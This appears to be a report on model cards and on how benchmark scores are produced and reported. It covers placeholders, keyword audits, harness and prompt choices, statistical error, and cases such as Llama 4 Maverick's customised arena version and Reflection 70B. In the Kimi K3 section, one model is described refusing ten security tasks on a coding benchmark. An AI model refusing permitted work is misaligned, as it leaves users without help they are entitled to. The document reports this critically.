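Users who can't find something in a card often ask on the model's discussion page. For *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025) collected discussions up to January 2024 and used a language model to pick out the 11,278 that contained questions. About 31% of these had no reply. The researchers then checked a random sample containing 419 questions by hand and matched 178 of them (42.5%) to a section of Mitchell and colleagues' template.

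Half of the 178 questions that fit were about basic model details, such as the training method, licence or maximum input length. Another 38 were about intended uses and 27 about training data. Of the questions that didn't fit, 82 were about how to use the model and 19 about the memory or hardware it needs. If cards also covered these two topics, as Toma and colleagues recommend, the share of questions that fit would rise to 67%. Hugging Face's template already has places for both topics.

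These percentages are upper limits, because they are correct only if the publisher would have written the particular detail the user wanted and the user would have found it. In 22 cases, the card already had the answer when the user asked.

Only one of the 419 questions was about results for a combination of groups, and none matched the sections on factors, ethical considerations or caveats. This doesn't show that nobody needs those sections, because people who post on Hugging Face are mostly trying to get a model to work. Mitchell and colleagues also had in mind the people a model affects, such as job applicants, who rarely visit its discussion page.

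### The most downloaded models in 2026

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these models, 99.6% had a card, 85.0% had a licence, 75.2% had safety-related fields, and 21.2% had a use policy (the developer's list of forbidden uses).

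The share of models with a use policy depends on how Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, are counted. Alibaba has a usage policy on its website, but the cards and licences don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out. Including it would nearly double the share, to about 40%. Their choice makes sense for someone who reads only the repository. They also argue that a policy nobody has agreed to may have no legal force.

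To measure how thoroughly cards cover safety, they counted words from a list based on the risk categories of NIST, the US standards agency. The largest categories were information security, with 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with 256, about half of the most popular models. A card could be counted in the second category without documenting any weapons risk, because the list includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a mention of "multilingual capabilities" would count. Similarly, the list for obscene and abusive content includes "synthetic", which on a model card usually describes training data.

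The blank card for test_model would also score on a keyword count, because its headings include "Bias" and "Environmental Impact", which are on the list, even though the fields below them are empty. A keyword count can show that a card uses certain words, but somebody has to read the card to find out whether the developer tested anything. Chae and colleagues looked at what cards say about safety and often found general warnings that a model may produce harmful content, without the test method or the failures observed.

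Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords. The developer mattered more, with Meta's and Google's cards using many of the words and Qwen's using few. Liang and colleagues did find a difference by popularity, as cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, against 191 for all cards. But they compared popular models with everything else on the hub, while Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another. A reader can expect a popular model to have a card, but can't tell from its rank among the top 500 how much the card covers.

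### Reading the gaps

"[More Information Needed]" means nobody filled in the field. The developer may not have done the work, may have done it without writing it down, or may have nothing to enter, as with a model that has no demo. Readers can't tell which from the placeholder, but they can ask the developer about that field.

If the publisher deletes a card's empty headings, readers lose a prompt to notice what is missing. Suppose one card for an untested model has the heading "Out-of-Scope Use" with a placeholder, while another card for the same model goes straight from the benchmark table to the licence. The second looks more professional but gives the reader less information. Someone who knows the template can spot the missing section, but most newcomers will not. A hub that penalised visible placeholders would give publishers a reason to delete them.

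Filled fields need the same scrutiny. "The model may have biases" applies to every language model, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them. A useful entry gives information that could differ between models, like "We tested English and French only." The most useful entries are those a reader can check, such as a named dataset or the revision of the base model.

### Better cards

One remedy is for the hub to refuse to publish a model until its owner has entered a licence and either named a base model or stated that there is none. These fields are short and usually easy to fill in. But stricter rules may lead people to comply without giving more information. Because the hub could reject incomplete results, the Trainer's programmers made the software remove them, so a partly described score became an empty list. Similarly, owners would probably fill a required section on limitations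 with stock sentences.

Legal scholars have objected more broadly that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often cost a lot and inform few people. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are technically skilled developers, not ordinary consumers. That is partly true, but skilled readers seem to overlook things too, since the answers to the 22 questions were already on the card. A required field would do least harm if it accepted "unknown" or "not tested" as an answer, in keeping with Mitchell and colleagues' advice on risks.

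Language models could also write the missing text. For Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, the task was to draft a card for a model or dataset from its research paper alone. They compared the drafts with 2,541 reference cards, which other language models had compiled from the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page. One of their measures is:

completeness = reference fields that the draft also fills / all filled reference fields

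If the reference has 20 filled fields and the draft fills 18 of them, its completeness is 90%, even if some of the 18 entries are wrong. Other measures assess the content of the entries. Zhang and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, so a model that fills more fields tends to be less faithful to the source. An invented entry is worse than a placeholder because readers can mistake it for real information.

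A language model could save people time by finding a licence or a learning rate that the developer published elsewhere, but even a better model couldn't report a safety test that nobody ran. When Zhang and colleagues had three models draft the same cards, the entries on ethical considerations were among the most similar, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject. Someone who knows the released model still has to check the draft, and the Trainer's unread comments suggest that some publishers won't.

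Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card. On it, the developer lists which other models influenced this one, for instance by generating its training data, and describes how they trained it to refuse harmful requests. The developer also reports how the model responds to direct requests, role-play and gradual pressure over several messages, with the size and date of each test. Benchmark scores are optional. The card has a field for anything the developer did not evaluate, and some questions accept "unknown" as an answer.

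The questions about other models cover information that is often missing from research papers too. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) examined 2,214 papers about small or adapted language models. Only 18.1% had both usable information about the original model and evidence of released files such as weights or code, and 5.6% linked directly to a Hugging Face repository.

Nobody has tested whether safety cards reduce misuse or help people choose models, which Chae and colleagues list as an open question. The safety card form is also several times longer than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. A large laboratory could complete it, but would still be reporting on itself. Chae and colleagues also want anyone who fine-tunes a model to update or replace its safety card, because further training can weaken the model's refusals. Many of the people who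 would have to do this now leave even the ordinary template blank.

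## How a benchmark score is produced and reported

Cards for large models usually have a long table of benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's card for its 2026 model, Kimi K3, gives a score of 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. NVIDIA repeats the score on its page about K3, where it calls such results "partner-reported".

To produce a benchmark score, a developer picks a version of the test, writes a prompt, limits how long the model can work, decides which answers count as correct and averages the results. These choices can shift a score by more than the gap between competing models.

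### Versions and subsets

Terminal-Bench (2026) is a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. In May 2026, its maintainers released version 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 tasks. One task had required a query in PostgreSQL, a database language, but its tests were written for a different language. Others depended on online files that had since changed, or allowed too few computing resources for a valid solution. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code program, gained 12.1% on the new version, although the model was the same.

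A new version can also be much harder. On the *GLM-5.3* card, Z.ai's model scores 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

AutomationBench measures how well agents do office work in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Moonshot AI tested models on the 600 public tasks. Z.ai used version 1.0.6, which corrects how the software handles empty values. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran 657 tasks from a private set and calculated the share of objectives that a model met without breaking any rules. EvalScope's *AutomationBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, says that scores on the public tasks only roughly indicate scores on the private ones.

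| Source of the AutomationBench score | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 29.1 | 27.2 |
| *GLM-5.3* | 46.2 | 41.0 |
| Artificial Analysis | 48.6 | 48.5 |

K3 is listed at 46.7 on Z.ai's card, and Fable 5 is listed at 29.1 on Moonshot's. A reader who compared those two scores would think K3 was far better, but the two models are less than two points apart on each card.

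Developers sometimes leave out tasks that they can't get to run. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, gives an example in its article *Why benchmarking is hard*. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of problems with its infrastructure. If a model solved 70% of those 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

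### Prompts and worked examples

The evaluation harness combines each question with instructions. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts. Two include an instruction to think step by step, and two require the response to end with a line in a fixed format. One of OpenAI's programs also gives some models general instructions, such as to be a helpful assistant, but gives none to reasoning models.

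When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much, so the prompts may have made no difference. The chat template then adds markers to the prompt, and a fault in the template can do far more damage, as it did to Kimi K2's tool calls.

A prompt can also include example questions with their answers, which show the model what form its answer should take. A "5-shot" score comes from prompts with five examples each.

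### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users noticed that the MMLU score of Meta's LLaMA model was much lower on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. MMLU has four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares eight models' scores from three programs that run the test: the original from the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the harness the leaderboard used, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI.

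All three gave five worked examples, and their prompts were almost the same. EleutherAI's version left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the answers. The larger difference was in how the programs determined the model's answer:

- The original program compared the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would rather have written something else.
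- HELM took the token that the model considered most probable overall. If that was "Zygote", the model got no point.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and text.

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers are at a disadvantage. An answer of three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a probability of 0.125, while one of six tokens with 0.6 each has only 0.047. Some programs correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which would rank the longer answer higher here.

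| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower on EleutherAI's harness and fell behind Falcon-40B. GPT-NeoX-20B, which did little better than guessing on the other two programs, gained about seven points, so the harness wasn't simply stricter. EleutherAI's contributors then changed their program to match the original. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues later found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that reordering the choices or changing how the program selects an answer could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking.

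### Temperature, length and reasoning effort

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example of how temperature can change a score. Suppose a model takes a true-or-false test, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, it gets 2/3 of them right on average. At 0, the software always picks the more probable answer, so the model gets every question right where that probability is above 1/2. This is 3/4 of the questions, so the score rises from 67% to 75% with the same weights. If the wrong answer were the more probable one on most questions, the score would fall.

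Testers use different temperatures. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) used 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others, while Moonshot AI used 1.0 for K3. A tester can't always use the same temperature for every model. According to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 rejects requests with a temperature of 0.

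Reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. If they reach the token limit first, the harness finds no answer and marks the question wrong. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs a limit above 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond. Limits vary widely. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* capped answers at 5,000 tokens even for models with reasoning switched on, whereas Z.ai set a limit of 163,840 tokens for GLM-5.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

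K3's scores all come from the highest level of reasoning effort, "max", and Z.ai advises anyone reproducing GLM-5.3's scores to use that level too. A company that runs either model at low effort to save money can expect lower scores on hard tasks.

### Tools and scaffolds

K3 scores 43.5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 56.0 with them. On longer tasks, the score also depends on the scaffold, the code around the model that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. Moonshot and Z.ai call this a "harness" in their footnotes. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

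Epoch AI considers a single, simple scaffold good enough for comparing models. A leading product such as Claude Code is better for finding out the most a model can do. But developers who customise the scaffold for each model may end up tuning it to the test. Scores also depend on the computer used. Anthropic found a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the most and least generous machine settings, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026).

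### Extracting and grading answers

The rule for extracting an answer from a model's reply can be very strict. On the Open LLM Leaderboard's test of 1,324 hard maths problems, models had to end with a particular sentence containing the answer. A reply that ended with "So it's 1/9" received no credit, even when 1/9 was correct. The scoring program also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

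Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company replaced this program with a more tolerant one and rescored all 3,751 models. The average model gained 4.66 points, or 61 more problems counted as solved. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, because they usually put the answer in a box, a notation the old program couldn't read. Following a required format is a useful skill, but it isn't what people consult a maths ranking to learn about.

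When a correct answer can be worded in many ways, testers often use another language model as the judge. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade sixteen models and Claude Opus 4.8 to grade four others. Other judges regraded a sample of 100 answers and agreed with the original grades on 89% to 94% of them. The paper concludes that the change of judge did not produce the results. That conclusion may be too strong for small gaps between models. Disagreements in both directions would mostly cancel out, but a slightly stricter judge would lower the scores of every model it graded.

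Developers also change how benchmarks are scored. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, Z.ai removed some checks against cheating because they could reject valid programs, and had a language model look for cheating instead. The reason is plausible, and the *GLM-5.3* card discloses the change but doesn't give the score under the official checks.

### Averaging

The last calculation, combining subject scores into one number, also involves a choice. Suppose a model gets 90% on a subject with 100 questions and 60% on a subject with 900. The average of the two subject scores is 75%, but the model answered 63% of all the questions correctly. The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged the subject scores for MMLU. In *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023), a discussion on Hugging Face, a user tried to average the subject scores from the harness's output and got a different number from the leaderboard's.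 The leaderboard's team replied that it processed the results with its own code.

K3's score of 93.5% on GPQA Diamond is probably an average over several runs, because no whole number of correct answers out of 198 questions gives that percentage. A model with 185 correct answers would score 93.4%, and one with 186 would score 93.9%.

### How much a score varies by chance

The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from its long-run average by chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly:

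standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 198), or 3.3 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors, or 6.4 points, of what the model would average on an endless supply of similar questions.

Two kinds of luck contribute to this error. A different set of questions might have been easier, and the model might have answered the same questions differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them:

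total variance = variance from the questions + variance from the answers

When someone repeats a test, the questions stay the same, so the two scores can differ only because the model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model always gets 60% of a test's 198 questions right, always gets 20% wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 20%. Its average score is 70%. Each even-chance question has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the rest have none, so the average variance per question is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The standard error of one run is therefore √(0.05 / 198), or 1.6 points. The difference between two runs includes the chance variation in both, so its standard error is √(2 × 0.05 / 198), or 2.2 points.

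If a developer reports 70% and an outsider gets 65%, applying the 3.3-point error to both runs gives an error of 4.6 points for the difference, and the gap looks normal. With the correct error of 2.2 points, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in forty, so the outsider would have good reason to look for a difference in the settings.

More runs reduce only the random variation in the model's answers. Averaging five runs lowers this model's total error from 3.3 to 2.9 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 2.8. Miller argues that lowering the temperature is a bad way to make the answers steadier, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance from the questions.

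Related questions also add less information than the same number of independent ones. MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail in German too. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 questions as independent, and 1.62 when grouping the ten versions of each problem.

Comparisons between models can be more precise if the tester has the results for each question. When both models take the same test, an easy set of questions helps both. If r is the correlation between their results, the error of the difference is:

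√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If two scores each have an error of 3.3 points and a correlation of 0.5, the error of their difference is 3.3 points, instead of 4.6 if they were uncorrelated. Wang compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and suggests a rule of thumb that, for many benchmarks, the error of the difference is about the same as the error of one model's score. By this rule, if two models each score around 93% on GPQA Diamond in a single run, they need to be about 3.6 points apart before the difference is convincing. All six models in Moonshot's table are within 3.1 points of each other, although averaging over several runs would make smaller gaps meaningful.

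Agents' scores also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two scaffolds. A score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of 0. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

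### Pass@k and the best of several runs

Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. To estimate this measure, called pass@k, testers can make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. With ten attempts and three successes, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92, compared with 0.30 for a single attempt. The higher number is relevant to a programmer who can run tests to find the working solution, and the lower one to someone who can't tell which of the five answers is right.

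A developer could also run the whole benchmark five times and publish only the best total. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with φ as its density and Φ(x) as the chance of a score below x, the best of five is on average this many standard deviations above the mean:

∫ x · 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16

The formula includes a factor of 5 because any of the five runs could be the best, and Φ(x)⁴ is the chance that the other four score lower. In the example with a 1.6-point error, picking the best run adds about 1.8 points. The same model could therefore have an average of 70%, a best run of 71.8% and a pass@5 of 79.4%. Its pass@5 is higher because, if it has a 50% chance of getting a question right on each try, it will almost always solve that question at least once in five attempts. Developers can unintentionally raise a score in a similar way if they try five prompts and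 keep the one that scores highest.

### Reading Kimi K3's score table

Moonshot AI compares K3 with five other models on 45 benchmarks. K3 has the highest score outright on only 14 of them, so Moonshot didn't leave out every test that K3 lost. The footnotes show where the scores come from, and scores on the same benchmark often come from different sources. For DeepSWE, Moonshot tested K3 in its own scaffold, Kimi Code, copied GLM-5.2's score from Z.ai's blog, and took the other four models' scores from the official leaderboard. The scaffold hardly mattered in this case, since K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 on the leaderboard, which used a simpler scaffold.

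On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot used each rival's best published score across several scaffolds, which favors the rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8, K3 88.3 and Claude Fable 5 88.0. These scores span 0.8 points, less than the 1.1 points that one of the 89 tasks is worth, so their order doesn't show which model is better.

K3's first place on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, depends on whether the software condenses the model's working text after 300,000 tokens. K3 scored 91.2 with condensing and 90.4 without it. The lower score ties with GPT-5.6 Sol's, which Moonshot copied from OpenAI.

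Refusals also complicate the comparison. Kimi Code Bench 2.0 is Moonshot's own benchmark, and some of its 80 tasks involve security. GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten tasks and scored 64.8, while K3 scored 72.9. If each refusal counted as zero in a simple average, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 74 on the 70 tasks it attempted. K3's score on those 70 tasks is unknown. A buyer should count the refusals if they need help with security work, but could reasonably ignore them if they build online shops.

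Claude Fable 5's column is marked "w/ fallback" because Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. This happened in 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks. Moonshot acknowledges that the fallback may have lowered Fable 5's score of 35.0, which is seven points below K3's.

Comparing two model cards can show how much a score depends on the tester. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, GPT-5.6 Sol has 58.0 on Moonshot's K3 card and 64.5 on Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* card. A model can also have a higher score on a competitor's card than on its own, as K3 does with 59.8 on Z.ai's card and 56.0 on Moonshot's. Claude Opus 4.8 has 57.9 on both.

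### Which benchmarks appear

Developers also choose which benchmarks appear in a table. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025, and found 231. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond and the maths competition AIME 2025, were common enough to compare many models.

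Baack and colleagues argue that developers use benchmarks more to present a narrative of progress than to measure it. The numbers alone don't prove this, since a new kind of model may need a new test, and older tests stop being useful once every model scores well on them. But developers know their results before they write the announcement, and the public can't see the tests they left out. A benchmark that only one developer reports gives little basis for comparing its model with others.

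### EvalCards

In 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) complained that many developers did not publish enough about their prompts for others to recreate them. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a standard form for this information, which would accompany the model card. On it, developers would state:

- the types of input and output they tested, such as text or images
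- the languages they tested, as opposed to those in the training data
- for each ability, the benchmark, the measure, the score and the prompting method, with the prompts available and zero-shot results (those without worked examples) in a separate column
- safety results in the same format
- any outside risk assessment, with the evaluator's name and a link
- footnotes with further details, such as links to the evaluation code

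The developer should also link to a procedure for challenging a claim, say who will respond and publish a timeline for doing so.

Dhar and colleagues tested the form by filling it in for three models, using public documents. In its announcement of Qwen3, Alibaba mentioned 119 training languages but didn't clearly identify the ones it had tested, so the researchers had to look up the languages in each benchmark. They also couldn't find the measure or the prompting method for many of the scores. The documents for OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, were fuller but gave a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six sets of tests. A model could reach that average while doing badly on one kind of harm.

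The form would make a card like Qwen3's much easier to check, but the form's main table has no columns for temperature, token limit, reasoning effort, scaffold, number of runs or standard error. Developers could put these in the footnotes, as Moonshot and Z.ai already do with many of them. For agents, a scaffold column would probably be more useful than the one for zero-shot results. Dhar and colleagues present the form as a first version and want to test whether people can use it to find the conditions behind a score and spot unsupported claims.

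## How far reported scores differ from independent results, and why

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest audit of published benchmark scores so far. The project is a public database that gathers scores from leaderboards, evaluation harnesses and other contributors, and shows what is missing from each score. It is separate from the similarly named EvalCards form. In June 2026 the database held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

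### What the audit counted

Each of the main findings applies to a different part of the database:

| Finding | Counted among | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that lack a basic setting | 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure | 96.5% |
| Basic settings filled in | 180 model-benchmark pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider | developers 0.0%, outsiders 16.6% |
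| Pairs with a single reporter | 49,865 model-benchmark pairs | 98.2% |
| Scores more than 5% apart | 181 groups of scores from several organisations | 51.9% |

The basic settings are the temperature and the limit on output tokens. For agent benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues also looked for a test plan and the limits on the agent's work, but found neither in any entry. These checks are lenient, because an entry can pass without reporting the prompt, the hardware or the number of runs.

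A blank field shows only that the database has no value for that setting. Moonshot AI gives Kimi K3's temperature in a footnote, for example, and copying the score without the footnote would leave the temperature field blank. The 0.0% for developers is therefore a good measure of how little information accompanies a score in the database, but some developers publish more than it suggests. Scores reported by outsiders had more settings filled in, but five in six were still blank.

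When a model's benchmark score comes from only one source, readers have nothing to compare it with, and that source is usually not the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the database has only outsiders' results for 95.5% of the 401 models and only the developer's for 1.5%. Developer-only reporting is most common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and least common on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

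### The 5% threshold

To compare scores from different organisations, Reuel and colleagues calculated:

divergence = (highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

Of the 181 groups, 94 were flagged because the result was above 0.05, a gap of more than 5 percentage points.

The audit flagged about 65 (7.2%) of the roughly 900 pairs that had more than one reporter. On MMLU-Pro, two or more organisations had tested 166 models, and the audit flagged six entries. The 181 groups are presumably those in which the organisations used the same measure, so the software could compare them. The rate of disagreement is 7% or 52% depending on what counts as comparable. Nobody chose the 181 groups to be representative, so the higher rate does not show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

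Some gaps are very large. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, LLM Stats lists 84.7% for GPT-5 and Artificial Analysis lists 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face lists 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact lists 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from one billion to 90 billion weights, so those two scores may well belong to different models. Reuel and colleagues warn that their software can mix up benchmarks that have ambiguous names, and the same can happen with models.

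### What the audit cannot show

The headline figures combine open-weight and closed models. GPT-5 is closed, and 95% of its 213 results lack a basic setting, so the problem also affects closed models. The database leans towards English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

Reuel and colleagues also find that the typical benchmark has only three of the 28 recommended documentation fields (10.7%). The figure is low mostly because their database takes much of its information from automatically written descriptions, which exist for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, those with such a description score 93% for completeness and the rest score 11%.

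The formula subtracts the lowest score from the highest, so it doesn't show whether developers tend to report the higher one. It also doesn't account for chance or show which score is right. Finding out why two scores differ requires investigating the individual case.

### Different settings

To check a claim that one model beats another, a tester has to run both under the same conditions, several times each.

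Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, did this with small open-weight models that solve maths problems. Most came from groups that had trained an existing model further and reported an improvement. The groups had tested their models at temperatures from 0 to 0.7, with output limits from about 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some averaged 64 attempts at each question, and others made only one.

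The researchers began by changing one setting at a time. They used three maths tests, including AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Switching to a different harness left one model's score unchanged but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. Models also did worse when the researchers cut the token limit or left out the chat template.

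They then reran all the models with the same harness on the same type of rented machine, using the temperature and top-p that worked best for each model. They ran the AIME tests ten times. The table shows the average scores for one starting model and five models that others trained from it. The number after each ± is the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
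| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

DeepSeek had reported 28.9% for the starting model on AIME 2024, almost exactly the score found in the rerun. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but in the rerun their models gained 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME 2024.

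With ten runs each, the error of the difference between Open-RS2 and the starting model is:

√(4.8²/10 + 7.7²/10) ≈ 2.9 points

The gain of 2.6 points is smaller than its error. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points with an error of 2.6, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and it improved by about as much on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that DeepScaleR was the only model trained from this starting point with robust gains across the tests.

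The Open-RS gains disappeared in a rerun under different conditions, and it remains unclear which of the original conditions had produced them. Luck in a single run probably doesn't explain the gains, because Hochlehnert and colleagues list the original scores as averages over 32 attempts, which should have removed most of its effect.

### When the independent tester is wrong

Independent testers can also score a model too low. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis gave Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, 36 points on its combined index. The company's software had not recognised answers in the form "The best answer is A", and correcting this raised Scout's score to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The larger Llama 4 Maverick rose only from 49 to 50, presumably because it used that wording less often. A reader who compared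 Meta's claims with the first results could have blamed Meta for the tester's mistake.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a similar problem with GLM-5.2. Z.ai recommends using the model with a prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 5% to 10% lower on maths benchmarks without that prompt. An outsider who used an ordinary prompt could therefore have found a gap above the audit's threshold even though neither side had made an error.

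Using the developer's prompt is fair when testing whether the developer's score can be reproduced. It is less clearly fair when comparing the model with others that had no such help, and a user who writes ordinary questions may get lower performance.

### Llama 4 Maverick: a different version

Sometimes the developer's score is real but belongs to a different model from the one released. LMArena is a website that rates models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which put that version in second place.

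Testers soon noticed that the model on LMArena was not the one people could download, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version typically wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to please human voters, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). It changed its rules and added the downloadable Maverick from Hugging Face to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

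The fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on LMArena have nearly the same rating. When the site's ratings are adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, the experimental version drops only from second to fifth place. Either the two versions differed in more than style, or the adjustment misses some of the stylistic features voters like.

Meta said it had been experimenting. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, blamed the uneven results people got elsewhere on services that had not yet set up the model properly. He also denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that."

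Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later admitted to the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can choose the most suitable version for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions.

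Meta had used the word "experimental" in its announcement, so a careful reader could have suspected a problem on the first day. But measuring the effect required running the released weights through the same test, which only LMArena could do.

### Reflection 70B: weights that did not match the claim

In the best-known older case, outsiders could not reproduce the claimed results using the published files. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a further-trained version of a Llama model, and called it the best open model in the world. Its announced scores included 89.9% on MMLU, 79.7% on MATH (competition problems) and 99.2% on GSM8K (school maths problems).

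Artificial Analysis tested the downloaded weights and found them worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong in the upload and gave some testers access to a private service. The service did better, but the testers could not see which model was running on it, and some users suspected it was passing their questions to a competitor's model. Shumer apologised a few days later.

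In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a review along with the weights and the test code. He had found a bug in the original scoring code that raised the two maths scores, and the corrected figures were 70.8% on MATH and 95.2% on GSM8K. The new MMLU score, 90.9%, was slightly higher than the announced score.

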